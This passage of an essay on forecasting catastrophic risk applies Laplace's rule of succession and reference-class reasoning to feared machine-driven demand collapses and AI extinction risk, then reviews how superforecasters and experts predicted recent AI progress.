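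The ratio also applies only to the existence of a convincing argument. Specific evidence has its own ratio. For example, if AI companies' profits were high while owners' spending and investment fell, that would be far more likely before a collapse caused by machines than at other times. This evidence would deserve a large ratio even if the essay that first mentioned it deserved no weight.

### The answer depends on what counts as a case

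If an argument hardly moves the probability, almost everything depends on where the probability starts. The usual starting point is a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a reference class, the set of past cases that resemble the new one. A base rate of zero is awkward, because it would make something impossible merely because it had not happened yet. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that avoids this. If an event has occurred s times in n trials, the chance that it occurs in the next one is

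(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that the chance is the same in every trial, and that before the first trial every possible value of that chance was equally likely.

The record can be counted as eight episodes in which people feared that machines would leave workers without jobs or firms without customers: the glut debate of 1819–20, the scare of the late 1920s, and the warnings of Wiener, Reuther, the Ad Hoc Committee, Leontief, Rifkin, and the readers of Frey and Osborne. None brought a collapse caused by machines, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a 10% chance that the next episode will. If we count years instead, the rule gives about a 0.5% chance of a collapse next year, because there has been none in 200 years.

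| What counts as a trial | Collapses | Trials | Chance in the next trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 0 | 200 | 0.5% |
| An episode | 0 | 8 | 10% |
| An episode, with 1950–64 counted as one | 0 | 6 | 12.5% |
| An episode, with the Depression blamed on machines | 1 | 8 | 20% |
| A workforce that machines could replace almost entirely (horses) | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| Nothing in the past is comparable | 0 | 0 | 50% |

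Some of the difference between the first two rows comes from the units. Eight episodes in 200 years is an average of one every 25 years, and the yearly count gives an 11% chance of at least one collapse in the next 25 years, close to the episode count's 10% for the next episode. The estimates can differ much more over a short period. The yearly count gives 1% for the next two years, while someone who uses the episode count and believes that the current alarm is the start of a ninth episode, which will end within those two years, would say 10%.

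The likelihood ratio can help a reader choose between them. If alarming essays appear almost regardless of what is coming, a new one is a poor reason to move from 1% to 10%. Counting episodes makes more sense if the reader thinks that the alarms coincided with unusually rapid changes in technology, and that those changes were the source of danger. In several decades, though, the alarms coincided with recessions instead.

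The lower rows of the table show what happens when people argue about which cases are comparable. They are not serious estimates, since a single species of animal is hardly a sample. Alexander gives a clearer example about extinction. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has killed everyone, which gives a base rate of roughly 0%. But in his telling, about a dozen human-like species gave rise to a cleverer one that wiped them out, which gives a base rate of roughly 100%. He doesn't believe the second figure, and his own estimate was 33%. Evolution is also very different from a company building a product. His point was that choosing between the two comparisons takes an argument, which brings back the inside view.

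People on the LessWrong forum, where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, call this "reference class tennis" and recommend avoiding it. That advice is fairer for arguments about extinction than for the demand-collapse argument, whose old and new versions closely resemble each other, which is a good reason to prefer one class.

### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, dealt with a related problem. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability if the calculation is right. The theory could be false, the model could leave something out, or the expert could have made a slip in the arithmetic. Let X be the disaster and A the argument about it. Then

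P(X) = P(X given A sound) × P(A sound) + P(X given A flawed) × P(A flawed)

Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. Suppose a safety argument puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, in which case the risk is one in 10,000. The second half of the formula multiplies those last two numbers to give one in ten million, a hundred times the original estimate. Lowering that estimate to one in a trillion would barely change the total, so only a more reliable argument could reduce it noticeably.

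This matters because experts do offer extremely small probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is roughly the chance of tossing 133 heads in a row. The physics may well justify such a figure, but no human argument is reliable enough for anyone to be that sure it contains no mistake.

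The same formula pulls very high estimates down. Imagine a reader who thinks that an argument like Citrini's, if sound, makes a collapse 90% likely within two years. None of the eight earlier episodes produced a sound argument for one, so Laplace's rule gives a 10% chance that the ninth does. If the argument is flawed, the reader falls back on the yearly count, 1% for two years:

0.90 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 9.9%

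A reader who has tested the doubtful steps and raised the chance that the argument is sound to 30% would get 27.7%. Most of either figure comes from the possibility that the argument is sound, whereas nearly all of the risk in the collider example came from the possibility that the argument was flawed. So a worried reader of Citrini should focus on checking the argument, while a reader of a safety calculation should also ask what would happen if it were wrong.

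Critics who are very confident that demand will hold up also have to allow for their own mistakes. If an economist's reasoning puts the chance of collapse at 0.1%, but there is a 5% chance that the reasoning is flawed and a 10% chance of collapse if it is, the overall estimate should be about 0.6%, which is still low but six times the original figure.

The fallback probability should not be zero, because a disaster can follow a flawed warning, as mass unemployment followed Slichter's.

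### Why survival is weaker evidence about extinction

People live through recessions and write about them, so historians would know if machines had caused a lasting collapse in demand in 1850 or 1930. Suppose the risk of such a collapse were either 1% or 50% per century. The chance of two centuries without one would be 98% at the lower risk and 25% at the higher, so the absence of a collapse favours the lower risk by about four to one.

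If human extinction carried the same two levels of risk, humanity would survive two centuries in 98% of worlds at the lower risk and in 25% at the higher. But historians in all the surviving worlds would find no extinction in their past, because an extinction would have left no historians. We would therefore find none in our own history, whichever risk is the true one.

Some philosophers count our existence as evidence, since people are more likely to exist today if the risk was low, and this restores the four-to-one ratio. Others say we should ignore it because we could not have observed the alternative. The record is no better evidence than the one for recessions on either view, and it is much worse on the second.

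Other evidence avoids the difficulty. Wars, plagues and nuclear accidents that fell short of extinction left witnesses, as did near misses. A long record of surviving asteroids and volcanoes, even taken at face value, is evidence only about asteroids and volcanoes. Another thousand years of surviving them would not help us predict how people would fare alongside machines more capable than they are.

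### How the outside view has done on AI

Predictions about AI itself provide a test, because many can now be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, some of them experts on the risks and others superforecasters, to forecast dangers to humanity. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years at some point by 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction by then. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups differed most about AI.

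The organisers paid participants for persuading one another, but few changed their minds. This was a very rough version of the experiment Trammell had imagined, in which people hear out a whole argument whether or not it appeals to them. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk seriously, so many participants had probably made up their minds before they came. About half the experts dropped out. One participant recalled spending 90 minutes on a single forecast and then waiting more than a week for comments on it.

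By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
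| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the superforecasters and the experts had expected slower progress in AI, and the superforecasters were more surprised. But both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. A general rule of distrusting exciting predictions would have improved the hydrogen forecasts but made the AI forecasts even worse.

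The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions. Individual forecasters in both did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Each formula is a kind of outside view. Their predictions for AI benchmarks differed widely, and the one that extended the trend was more accurate.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers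 was that AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, and a computer-checked proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November.

Todd included his own mistakes. He made some of his forecasts for LEAP, a three-year panel that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as tracking experts, superforecasters and the public. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older rate, so he often guessed halfway between. He was using the outside view throughout, but he had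 difficulty choosing which past trend to extend.

"Almost everyone" is a little too strong. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports on a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against an actual 40.7%. The respondents were fairly close on some other tests and 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. Superforecasters were sometimes less sceptical than other groups. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that they expected AI to beat top human forecasters by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2033. Even 2028 was too late, since *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on standard questions.

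The tournament results give no reason to trust people about the harm just because they foresaw this progress. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so the most accurate quarter of participants was not clearly more or less worried than the rest. This evidence is weak, because there were only 38 questions and many were unrelated to AI, but it doesn't favour either side.

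Economic forecasts over the same 18 months support the same conclusion. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on total output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. AI became far more capable than they expected, but the predicted disruption still hadn't arrived. Harm depends on further steps, such as how fast employers reorganise or whether safety methods work, and being right about test scores doesn't show that someone will be right about those steps.

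If the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises had treated the first two, about capability and incentives, as certain and kept their other estimates the same, their overall figure would have risen only from 1% to about 1.4%. They were optimistic mostly because they believed people could contain the damage, an ability no benchmark has tested. Faster progress might still weaken that belief by leaving less time to prepare.

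Estimates this small are also sensitive to the format in which people give them. In a public survey connected with the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One employee of the institute, giving a personal view, thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, but researchers have done little research on how people forecast very low probabilities.

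AI forecasters may eventually do better. Alexander's main question about them is how far their skill will carry over from standard questions to others, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Extinction is even harder to forecast, because forecasters improve by finding out which of their predictions were wrong, and neither people nor AIs have any past human extinctions to learn from.
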